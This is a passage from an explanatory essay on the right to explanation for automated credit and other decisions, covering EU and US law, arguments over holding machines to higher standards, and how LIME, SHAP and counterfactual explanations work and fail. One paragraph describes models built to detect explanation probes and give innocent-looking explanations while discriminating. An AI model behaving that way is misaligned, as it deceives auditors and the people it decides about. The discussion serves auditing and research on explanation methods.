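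In February 2025 the court ruled on what such a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her creditworthiness insufficient. The court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how the system worked and how it reached the result in their case. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. It may be enough to tell people how much different data about them would have changed the result.

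This comes much closer to Selbst and Powles's reading than to Wachter and colleagues'. The word "actually" is also important, because it requires the explanation to be faithful and not just plausible. For the applicant with a debt of 30,000, the bank could comply by saying that it had weighed income against debt, that the debt over 20,000 had cost two points, and that the same income with a debt of 20,000 would have been enough. (The score would then have been 2, and the pass mark is 1.)

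The court did not say how people can check that such an account is true. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The authorities are already busy, so companies may be able to use this procedure to delay. The procedure is still a considerable improvement on *Loomis*, in which the company could simply refuse to disclose its method.

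### Article 86 and the new rules on consumer credit

The GDPR's rules cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. If a loan officer seriously considers each case and also looks at a score, the applicant may have no claim to an explanation of the decision or the score. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, fills part of this gap. As Tech Policy Press's *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* notes, Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

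The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, even if a human makes the final decision. The list includes systems used for hiring, public benefits and assessing consumers' creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. People request the explanation from the organisation that used the system, not the company that built it. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it adds most when a human was involved in the decision.

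The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems. For the listed uses, that chapter would apply from December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on that definition, so a postponement would make it uncertain which systems the right covers in the meantime.

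For loans, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive is less well known but may be more useful. Member states have had to apply its rules since 20 November 2026, and it covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, though not mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing to assess someone's creditworthiness, the person can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, and for a human to review the decision. These rights apply even if the assessment is only partly automated, and they don't depend on whether the system is on a list of high-risk systems.

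None of these laws gives people everything they are owed according to the moral arguments. The laws mostly cover how a system reached a decision, with little on why its criteria are good ones. Vredenburgh's normative explanation must include that justification, and Taylor's mortgage applicant needs it too. These rights also belong to individuals, so they do not give the public the account that Lazar thinks it is owed.

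### Refusing credit in America

American lenders had to explain credit refusals long before deep learning became a concern. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the regulation that implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. This applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. The lender may not say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

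For a scoring system based on a weighted sum, the commentary describes a method of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. Take the bank that scores its applicants as income minus twice the debt, and suppose that those who only just pass have an average income of 50,000 and a debt of 20,000:

| | Points for income | Points for debt | Score |
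|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Average applicant at the pass mark | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Shortfall | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Debt is the main reason for the refusal because it accounts for two of the three missing points. The law requires little more explanation than this. According to the commentary, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the time was too long or too short, or why it matters. The applicant then knows where to look for a mistake but may not know how to improve a later application.

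Mittelstadt and colleagues wrote in 2016 that American credit law effectively ruled out machine learning in credit scoring, but lenders did not treat the law as a prohibition. Many still use weighted sums, but the online lender Upstart has built its business on machine learning. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, told Upstart that it had no plans to take action against the company over its lending model. The credit bureau Equifax developed a neural network for scoring in which an increase in any one factor can move the score in only one direction, so that it could give reasons for a low score. The small loan network also has this property, since more debt never raises a score and more income never lowers one. Other lenders use a less restricted model and calculate the reasons afterwards with a separate method.

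In a circular of May 2022, the bureau stated that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A second circular, in September 2023, warned them against picking the nearest match from the regulation's sample list of reasons. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of what they buy, for example, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender should say which purchases counted against them. Circulars only interpret the law, so the duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on them.

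The 2022 circular also says that methods for calculating reasons after the fact only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for some models. A lender could therefore send every refused applicant a list of four reasons and still break the law if the list doesn't match what the model did.

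## Is it fair to demand more explanation from machines than from people?

The American rules on explaining credit refusals apply whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision. If a computer made it, the lender can at least try to check the stated reasons against the model's calculations. The lender has no such record of a loan officer's thinking, and the officer may sincerely cite the applicant's debt when the real reason was a dislike of their accent. If people accept this from an officer, it may seem unfair to expect more from a machine.

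### The double-standard argument

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues, makes this case in detail. It criticizes a British House of Lords committee, which said in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but think demands like the committee's are for the wrong kind of explanation.

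They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining what something does. One can describe its physical make-up, describe how its parts work together, or treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals. People usually explain each other in the last way. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, nobody asks about her neurons. Judges and officials explain their decisions in similar terms. The argument then runs as follows:

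1. People can't report the mental processes behind their decisions, and they often mistake their own motives.
2. Others nevertheless accept explanations in terms of beliefs and goals, even for serious decisions.
3. The standard of explanation should depend on what is at stake, and not on who or what decides.
4. Machines can meet the standard that people meet.
5. So machines should not have to meet a higher one.

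A machine's equivalent of a person's reasons would be a statement of which factors counted for and against the applicant, or what would have changed the result. Zerilli and colleagues allow one exception. If machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, regulators could reasonably hold them to a stricter standard to get the best performance from them.

Under the European court's 2025 ruling on credit scores, a company must give roughly this level of detail, but its explanation must also accurately describe how the decision was made. An explanation from a loan officer who misjudges their own motives would fail that test, as would an inaccurate explanation from a model.

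### Do people know their own reasons?

The evidence for the first premise comes from psychology. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe what causes their judgements and instead infer a plausible cause, much as an outsider would.

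In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a card trick to test people's explanations of their own choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials they secretly swapped it for the other one. Participants noticed at once in only 13% of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26% even including those who later said they had suspected something. When participants missed the swap, they explained a choice they had not made. One praised earrings that only the woman in the wrong photograph was wearing.

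These experiments show that sincere reasons can be false, but not that they usually are. The stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason to give. Ben Newell and David Shanks also objected in 2014 that position may have mattered only indirectly, because shoppers who looked from left to right and found no difference may have settled on the last pair they examined.

An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, also from 1977, is closer to lending. They gave 128 students a description of a woman applying for a job and varied details such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. They compared how much each detail influenced the students' judgements with how much the students thought it had. The two were mostly unrelated, except in judgements of her intelligence, where everybody knows that grades count. So a loan officer who applies written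 rules about income and debt can probably say truthfully why they refused someone, while one who goes by a general impression of reliability may not be able to.

Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues trace the special worry about algorithms to people's mistaken belief that they understand how other people make decisions. If they are right, the double standard comes partly from this mistake. One could correct it either by asking more of people, such as requiring loan officers to use written criteria, or by asking less of machines.

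### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine it is often more important to know that something works than why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials proved the theory false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at higher rates than those who weren't.

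London concludes that when doctors know little about causes, they should prefer a more accurate system to one that is easier to follow. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", although researchers disagree about whether simpler models are less accurate.

London applies this even to a standard example in favour of interpretable models. A model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was correct because hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home might have killed them. London replies that the model predicted who would die under normal care, and that hospitals should use it only for the task on which it has been tested. That is sound advice, but someone first has to notice that predicting deaths under normal care is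 different from deciding who can safely go home. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, knew about the problem because a method that produces readable rules had found the same pattern in the data.

The debate in medicine has since moved towards a compromise. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a convincing case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explainability.

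### What the tests would have to show

London's argument depends on rigorous testing. Developers must state exactly what a system is for, check it on data from different places, and then compare it with current practice in a trial that follows real patients and measures results that matter to them. Hospitals must keep checking it afterwards. Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) ran roughly this kind of study with about 55,000 Swedish women. One radiologist working with an AI system found 261 breast cancers, while two radiologists found 250.

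Such tests are less common in medicine than the argument implies. Eric Wu and colleagues (2021) examined 130 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and found that the developers of 126 had reported tests only on previously collected data.

Outside medicine, it is often unclear what a trial should measure. A bank that uses a neural network to screen loan applicants can't easily check whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its decisions also affect the outcomes it is trying to predict, since a high interest rate can push a borrower into default. A trial might prove that the network reduces the bank's losses, but this gives a rejected applicant no reason to think the refusal was fair. In hiring, people may not agree on what makes a good employee, so there is no settled way to define the accuracy of a hiring system.

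Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, adds that accurate systems don't always lead to accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the final decision. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they mostly kept their first answer. People can also rely on a system too much. Among 181 recruiters assessing job candidates, those helped by a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those helped by one with 75%, apparently because they made less effort. The bank would therefore have to test its officers and the network together. Buijsman expects good explanations to help people judge when to follow a system, but acknowledges that the usual kinds have made little difference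 in experiments.

### A stricter standard for machines

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues in 2022 that some machine decisions need an explanation of how the machine works. Their main example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and the control software pushed it down. Investigators had to learn that the design relied on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it would not help anyone prevent the next crash.

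Engineers can often find out how software makes decisions and change it, but nobody can redesign a loan officer's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude from this that people bear more responsibility for how machines decide than for how humans do, and should hold machines to a higher standard by default.

Suppose a fault in the bank's records counts an applicant's debt of 15,000 twice, and the network refuses the loan. The applicant can spot the mistake if the bank writes that a debt of 30,000 was too high. But the bank needs to find the fault in its records, or it will keep refusing other people. This argument therefore implies that the bank has a duty to investigate its machines more closely than its staff, but not that applicants have a right to technical details.

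Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that explanations in terms of beliefs can fail. A large network may base its output on a combination of inputs that nobody has a word for. If a loan refusal depended on a hidden neuron that responds to some mixture of forty payment dates and amounts, "payment history" would be only a guess at what the neuron represents. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that people must then explain the network's design instead. This might help an engineer, but the applicant would find it as useless as a page of arithmetic. A loan officer's hunch can be just as hard to put into words, but the bank can tell its officers not to act on hunches. It would be consistent to apply the same rule to the network and not let it decide.

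### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that humans and machines may be equally opaque but thinks human opacity is safer. Human minds evolved slowly and work much alike, so people know roughly what hidden motives to expect. AI systems change quickly and differ widely in their data and goals. Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that follows its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human official would secretly want to do. A more ordinary worry is that machines will discriminate in new ways that people won't know to look for.

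This worry is plausible for loans. An applicant who suspects a loan officer of prejudice can guess what kind it might be. Few would guess the patterns that Tobias Berg and colleagues (2020) found in about 250,000 purchases from a German online shop. Customers were less likely to pay if they used an Android phone, ordered at night or typed their names without capital letters. The researchers could see which details mattered because they used a simple statistical model. In a large network, the same patterns might go unnoticed.

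But Hill exaggerates how uniform people are. Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues reported in 2007 that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. A bank's network at least gives the same score to everyone with the same data. Hill's argument is strongest for new systems with unusual inputs, and weaker for systems with a long record of use that consider only income and debt.

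### One model for everyone

A loan officer might see a few hundred applicants a year, while a single network can decide about millions, which is one argument for demanding more explanation from the network. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people, such as supreme court judges, have just as much influence, and that the standard of explanation should rise with the stakes for people too.

When several lenders use the same model, they make the same mistakes. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants who would repay. If loan officers make the decisions and their mistakes are unrelated, all three banks will refuse only 1 in 1,000 of these applicants. If the banks share a model, all three will refuse 100 in 1,000. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when they repeatedly shut out the same people. In practice,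 the difference between models and loan officers is smaller than in this example, because officers at different banks often share the same prejudices.

An explanation would help an applicant whom every lender refuses, since she can't get a loan by trying another bank. It would also take relatively little work per decision, because one investigation of a widely used model can cover millions of decisions. But lenders could solve part of the problem by using different models, without explaining their decisions.

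### Answering for one's reasons

A loan applicant can ask an officer follow-up questions, and the bank can discipline an officer who gives bad answers. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need the threat of punishment because their motives can lead them to do wrong, while a machine has no such motives. That may be true of the network, but the bank that chose it does have motives, including wanting to spend less on checking the network's mistakes.

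They also doubt that having to justify oneself to others improves decisions much. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which someone asked to go first at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason and 93% agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". With twenty pages, 24% agreed in both cases, and a real reason raised this to 42%. People seem to pay more attention to reasons when more is at stake, so the experiment does little to show that a loan applicant would accept an empty reason for being refused.

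Giving a reason can also affect what people do next. In a follow-up to the photograph experiment, participants tended to choose the face they had been tricked into defending. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect on political opinions when they gave people false feedback about their survey answers. Many then defended views opposite to the ones they had expressed, and some of the change in attitude was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons. A reason that was false at first can thus become a fairly good guide to a person's later behaviour.

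A loan officer who says they refused an applicant because the debt was over 20,000 will face awkward questions if they approve the next applicant with the same income and debt, so they have a motive to stick to the rule. A separate program that writes explanations for a neural network has no such effect on the network's next decision. But the officer's later consistency doesn't help the first applicant, who may actually have been refused because of their accent.

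The bank can make the same kind of commitment as an officer by publishing its grounds for refusal and correcting any decision that departs from them. Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, recommends that public agencies using AI keep the standard of explanation that already applies to human decisions. The agency remains fully responsible, and people can question it in ordinary language. This is a single standard, as Zerilli and colleagues want, but it applies to the organisation, which cannot use the network as an excuse.

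### Decisions that should not be delegated

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who makes it. A parent who sees one child hit another asks for a reason, but needs none when a child suddenly starts dancing. A bank can use an opaque system to flag suspicious card payments, because the customer can confirm that a payment was genuine. A principle that all AI must be explicable would needlessly rule out such uses. A loan refusal does need an explanation, so Robbins thinks an opaque system shouldn't make that decision.

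Robbins argues that explaining the system's outputs would not solve this. If the explanation for a refusal includes the applicant's height, someone at the bank has to recognise that height is a bad ground and overrule the system. But if the bank already knows which grounds are acceptable, it could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

The catch is less serious than it sounds. The bank may know that income and debt are acceptable grounds without knowing how much each should count or that debt becomes more of a problem above 20,000. Training can supply these numbers, and in the small loan network the bank can read them afterwards. Recognising a bad ground when it turns up is also easier than listing every good one in advance. Robbins accepts that explanations might reveal useful grounds nobody had thought of, but says that people could then write these into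 an ordinary program too. His objection is therefore stronger against letting opaque networks make such decisions than against using machine learning to find out what matters.

Some of the uses that Robbins considers harmless also need more testing than he suggests, such as software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He cites figures in which it recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators. He argues that it can't make things worse, since a missed case would have been missed anyway, although he notes the concern that operators might come to depend on it. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, published in 2021, operators recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests when the software alerted them and 90.5% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

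Buijsman agrees that the decision is what needs explaining, and looks for ways opaque systems can contribute without making the decision themselves. In one arrangement, a health insurer lets a system approve claims that score highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. If the bank did this, the network would grant the easy loans and an officer would decide the rest. Every refused applicant could then get reasons from the person who refused them, and written criteria would make those reasons more trustworthy. However, the officers would know that the network had not approved any of the files they received, and they might refuse an applicant because of that while recording a different reason. The bank could reduce this risk by mixing in some files that the network would have approved.

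## Do the methods for explaining models give the reasons that ethics asks for?

A bank that lets a large neural network refuse loans can try to give each applicant a post-hoc explanation. Researchers have invented hundreds of methods for this. The ethical and legal debate is mostly about LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanation, and the small loan network makes it possible to check by hand what a bank could tell an applicant with each of them. The network's formula is

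score = max(0, x − y) − 2·max(0, y − 2)

where x is income and y is debt, both in units of 10,000. The refused applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 3, which gives a score of −1. The pass mark is 1.

### LIME: a simpler model for similar cases

Most complicated curves look almost straight over a short distance. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea in LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The procedure needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. For the refused applicant, it has four steps:

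1. Invent many similar applicants by changing the income and debt.
2. Run the network on each of them and record the scores.
3. Give more weight to the invented applicants who are closest to the real one.
4. Find the weighted sum that best fits these scores, and report its weights as the explanation.

For text, LIME removes words instead of changing numbers, and for images it greys out patches.

Four invented applicants are enough to fit a weighted sum to the loan network. If their incomes and debts are each 2,500 above or below the real applicant's, the best-fitting sum has a weight of 1 for income and −3 for debt. These are the network's true rates for anyone whose debt is over 20,000 but below their income. If the differences are 20,000, the weights are about 0.6 and −2.1, because some of the invented applicants now have low debts or debts above their incomes. An applicant who relied on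 these weights would think they needed 32,000 more income to gain the two missing points, when 20,000 would be enough.

Somebody therefore has to decide how similar the invented applicants should be to the real one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is very irregular even near the case in question, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that chance also affects the explanation, because LIME picks its invented cases at random.

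LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts in an atheist newsgroup from posts in a Christian one, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were from the atheist group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57%.

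### SHAP: dividing up the difference from another applicant

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. The members join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the winnings rise when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to models and called the method SHAP. The features, such as income and debt, take the place of the members. What they divide is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. The value for feature i is

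φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. f(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, which is always ½ when there are two features.

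The reference can be another applicant. Two possible choices, both of whom the bank approved, give these scores:

| Values taken from the refused applicant | Reference: income 3, debt 1 | Reference: income 6, debt 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Income only | 3 | −1 |
| Debt only | −2 | 1 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

When the comparison is with the applicant who has an income of 3 and a debt of 1, income gets ½ × [(3 − 2) + (−1 + 2)] = +1, and debt gets ½ × [(−2 − 2) + (−1 − 3)] = −4. These add up to −3, the difference between the two scores. When the comparison is with the applicant who has an income of 6 and a debt of 3, income gets −2 and debt gets 0.

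With the first comparison, the bank would write that debt was the reason for the refusal and that income counted in the applicant's favor. With the second, it would write that income was the only reason and debt made no difference. Both letters would be correct, although they are about the same applicant, network and score.

SHAP programs usually average over many reference cases, often a sample of the training data. Averaging the two comparisons above gives −0.5 for income and −2 for debt. The result still depends on which reference cases are chosen, but averaging makes that choice harder to notice.

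Simple models have the same problem. For a weighted sum, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The official commentary on American credit law describes the same calculation, but uses the average for people who only just passed. That comparison is sensible because applicants want to know why they fell short. But a bank that can choose any comparison group has some freedom to choose the reason it gives.

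Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The values must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature must not get a lower value if a change to the model makes its contribution larger. These are good rules for dividing up a score, but they don't ensure that applicants can learn from the values what to do next, or that debt should count at all.

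### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people how their data would have had to differ for them to get another result. In their example, a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that they would have got the loan with £45,000. A computer can find such statements by looking for an imaginary applicant x′ who makes this quantity as small as possible:

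λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part shrinks as the imaginary applicant's score f(x′) approaches the desired score y′. The second part, d, is the distance between the imaginary applicant and the real one, x. The computer raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. This is roughly training in reverse, since the computer changes the applicant's data and keeps the weights fixed.

The loan network is simple enough to solve directly. With a debt of 3, the applicant would need an income of 6, since 6 − 3 − 2 = 1. With an income of 4, the debt would have to fall to about 2.33. The bank could therefore tell the applicant that an income of 60,000, or a debt of about 23,300, would have been enough.

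Which change is smaller depends on how the bank measures distance. Measured in money, the change in debt is smaller, because debt would have to fall by about 6,700 while income would have to rise by 20,000. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by 30,000 and debts by 5,000, the rise in income counts as the smaller change. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals and taking into account which facts a person can change.

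Applicants can use a counterfactual explanation without knowing anything about neural networks, and the European Court of Justice has accepted that something like it may satisfy the law. But a counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same. In a larger network, someone who changes jobs to earn more might lose points for having just started a new job. The method also works poorly on images. Tiny changes to many pixels can change a network's answer, so the nearest counterfactual to a photograph may look exactly like the original.

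None of these explanations shows whether the penalty for debt above 20,000 is fair. Even if the penalty comes from years of unfair lending, LIME will still measure it, SHAP will include it in the total for debt, and a counterfactual will help applicants avoid it.

### How researchers have tested the methods

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three supported its method only with a few convincing examples, and one in five included a test with users. Convincing examples are weak evidence because an explanation can look sensible without being true. If the model relies on something absurd, an accurate explanation can also look absurd.

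Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for methods that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise the labels. In both cases the highlighting should change a great deal, because the network's weights no longer encode anything useful about the images.

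Two of the methods, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, passed. Guided backpropagation and a related method produced almost the same picture when the weights were random. With other methods, the numbers behind the pictures changed, but people could still recognise the outline of a bird and might have taken it for an explanation. Some of the pictures also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

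Later work made the failures less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. In tests on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that numerical comparisons sometimes detected differences between pictures that looked alike to people. Researchers still use the tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomizing a new image classifier's weights considerably changed the highlighting. Passing shows that an explanation depends on what the network has learned, which is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

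Dishonest developers can also exploit a weakness in LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, and a developer can build a model that treats these inputs differently from real people's data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built discriminatory models for which both methods produced innocent-looking explanations. Researchers have since proposed defences, including one in *SHLIME* (2025), but an auditor who suspects a bank of hiding something should still not rely on these explanations alone.

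The methods often give different answers, which is a problem for honest users. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. They then compared six methods on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which had 20 features compared with seven in the COMPAS data. When the researchers asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on, in 86% of the answers the practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

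Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients mostly agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages them, and both measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Integrated gradients mostly agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, and both divide up an output among the features. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. In the loan network, changing an applicant's debt can have a large effect on the output even though debt accounts for none of the difference between that applicant's output and another's. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. The choice of method would then matter less, but several methods can agree on a misleading answer.

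### What attributions cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that SHAP values can be useless for predicting how a model's output will change when someone's data change. Their theorem covers every method with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have. First, the values add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model.

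Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the score, and has only the SHAP values to go on. For any rule the applicant might use to answer,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "lower" across all the models for which "lower" is the right answer, and specificity is the corresponding probability for "higher". A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so the theorem implies that no rule can do better than a coin flip for every model. The theorem holds for any type of model flexible enough to bend in a few places, which includes neural networks of moderate size.

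SHAP values depend on how the model treats reference cases that may be very different from the applicant. Two models can give the applicant the same SHAP values even though more income would help under one and hurt under the other. Even the small loan network shows part of the problem. When the reference case is the applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 3, debt has a SHAP value of zero, but paying off about 6,700 of debt would have won the loan.

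The theorem covers the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with ordinary neural networks. They trained ten networks on each dataset and tried to predict, from the explanations of 20 cases, whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the feature mattered at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method did well on images. For questions like these, the researchers recommend running the model many times on changed inputs, which is also a way to find and check counterfactuals.

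Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a different limit in *The Attribution Impossibility*, and a computer has checked the core of their proof. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and always put one feature above the other. In their example, a lender retrains a credit model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The explanation method SHAP may then rank income first in about half of the models and the debt-to-income ratio first in the others. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

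The retrained models really do rely on different features, so SHAP is not wrong to explain them differently. But this means the main reason in a refusal letter could depend on a random number. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the SHAP values from at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where two features are equally important. This gives a stable account of what the data support. However, the company used only one of those models to refuse the applicant, and the average may not describe it. European law requires an account of the procedure the company actually applied.

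Researchers still don't agree on how to measure whether an explanation is faithful. According to *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), several common measures give unreliable rankings even for transparent models, where the right answer is known. The paper proposes turning each explanation into a small predictor and testing it on new data. This measures how much useful information an explanation contains, but an explanation could predict well and still misdescribe how the model works.

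### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, it could replace the black box. If the explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, people can't tell which ones, so they can't fully trust it or the model. Rudin also thinks that many models usually fit the same data about equally well, and that at least one of them is likely to be simple. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker rule she proposed would require anyone selling a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

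The argument about wrong explanations applies best to approximations such as LIME. A counterfactual can be exactly right, since the bank can check it by running the network on the changed data. But it leaves most of the model unexplained. Applicants who receive one still don't know how the bank treats other people, which they could find out from a readable model.

The standard example is the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk because past patients with asthma had received intensive care. In the 1990s, researchers compared several models for predicting deaths from pneumonia. A neural network scored 0.86 on a common measure of accuracy, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77. The researchers still decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have corrected for the asthma pattern, but the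 network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed.

Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Doctors can look at each curve and see how a feature such as age or blood pressure changes the predicted risk. The model was about as accurate as the best black boxes the researchers compared it with. It had also learned the asthma pattern and a similar one for patients with a history of chest pain. Doctors can see such a term and remove it, but they still have to know enough about hospitals to recognise that it is dangerous.

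### Is accuracy lost?

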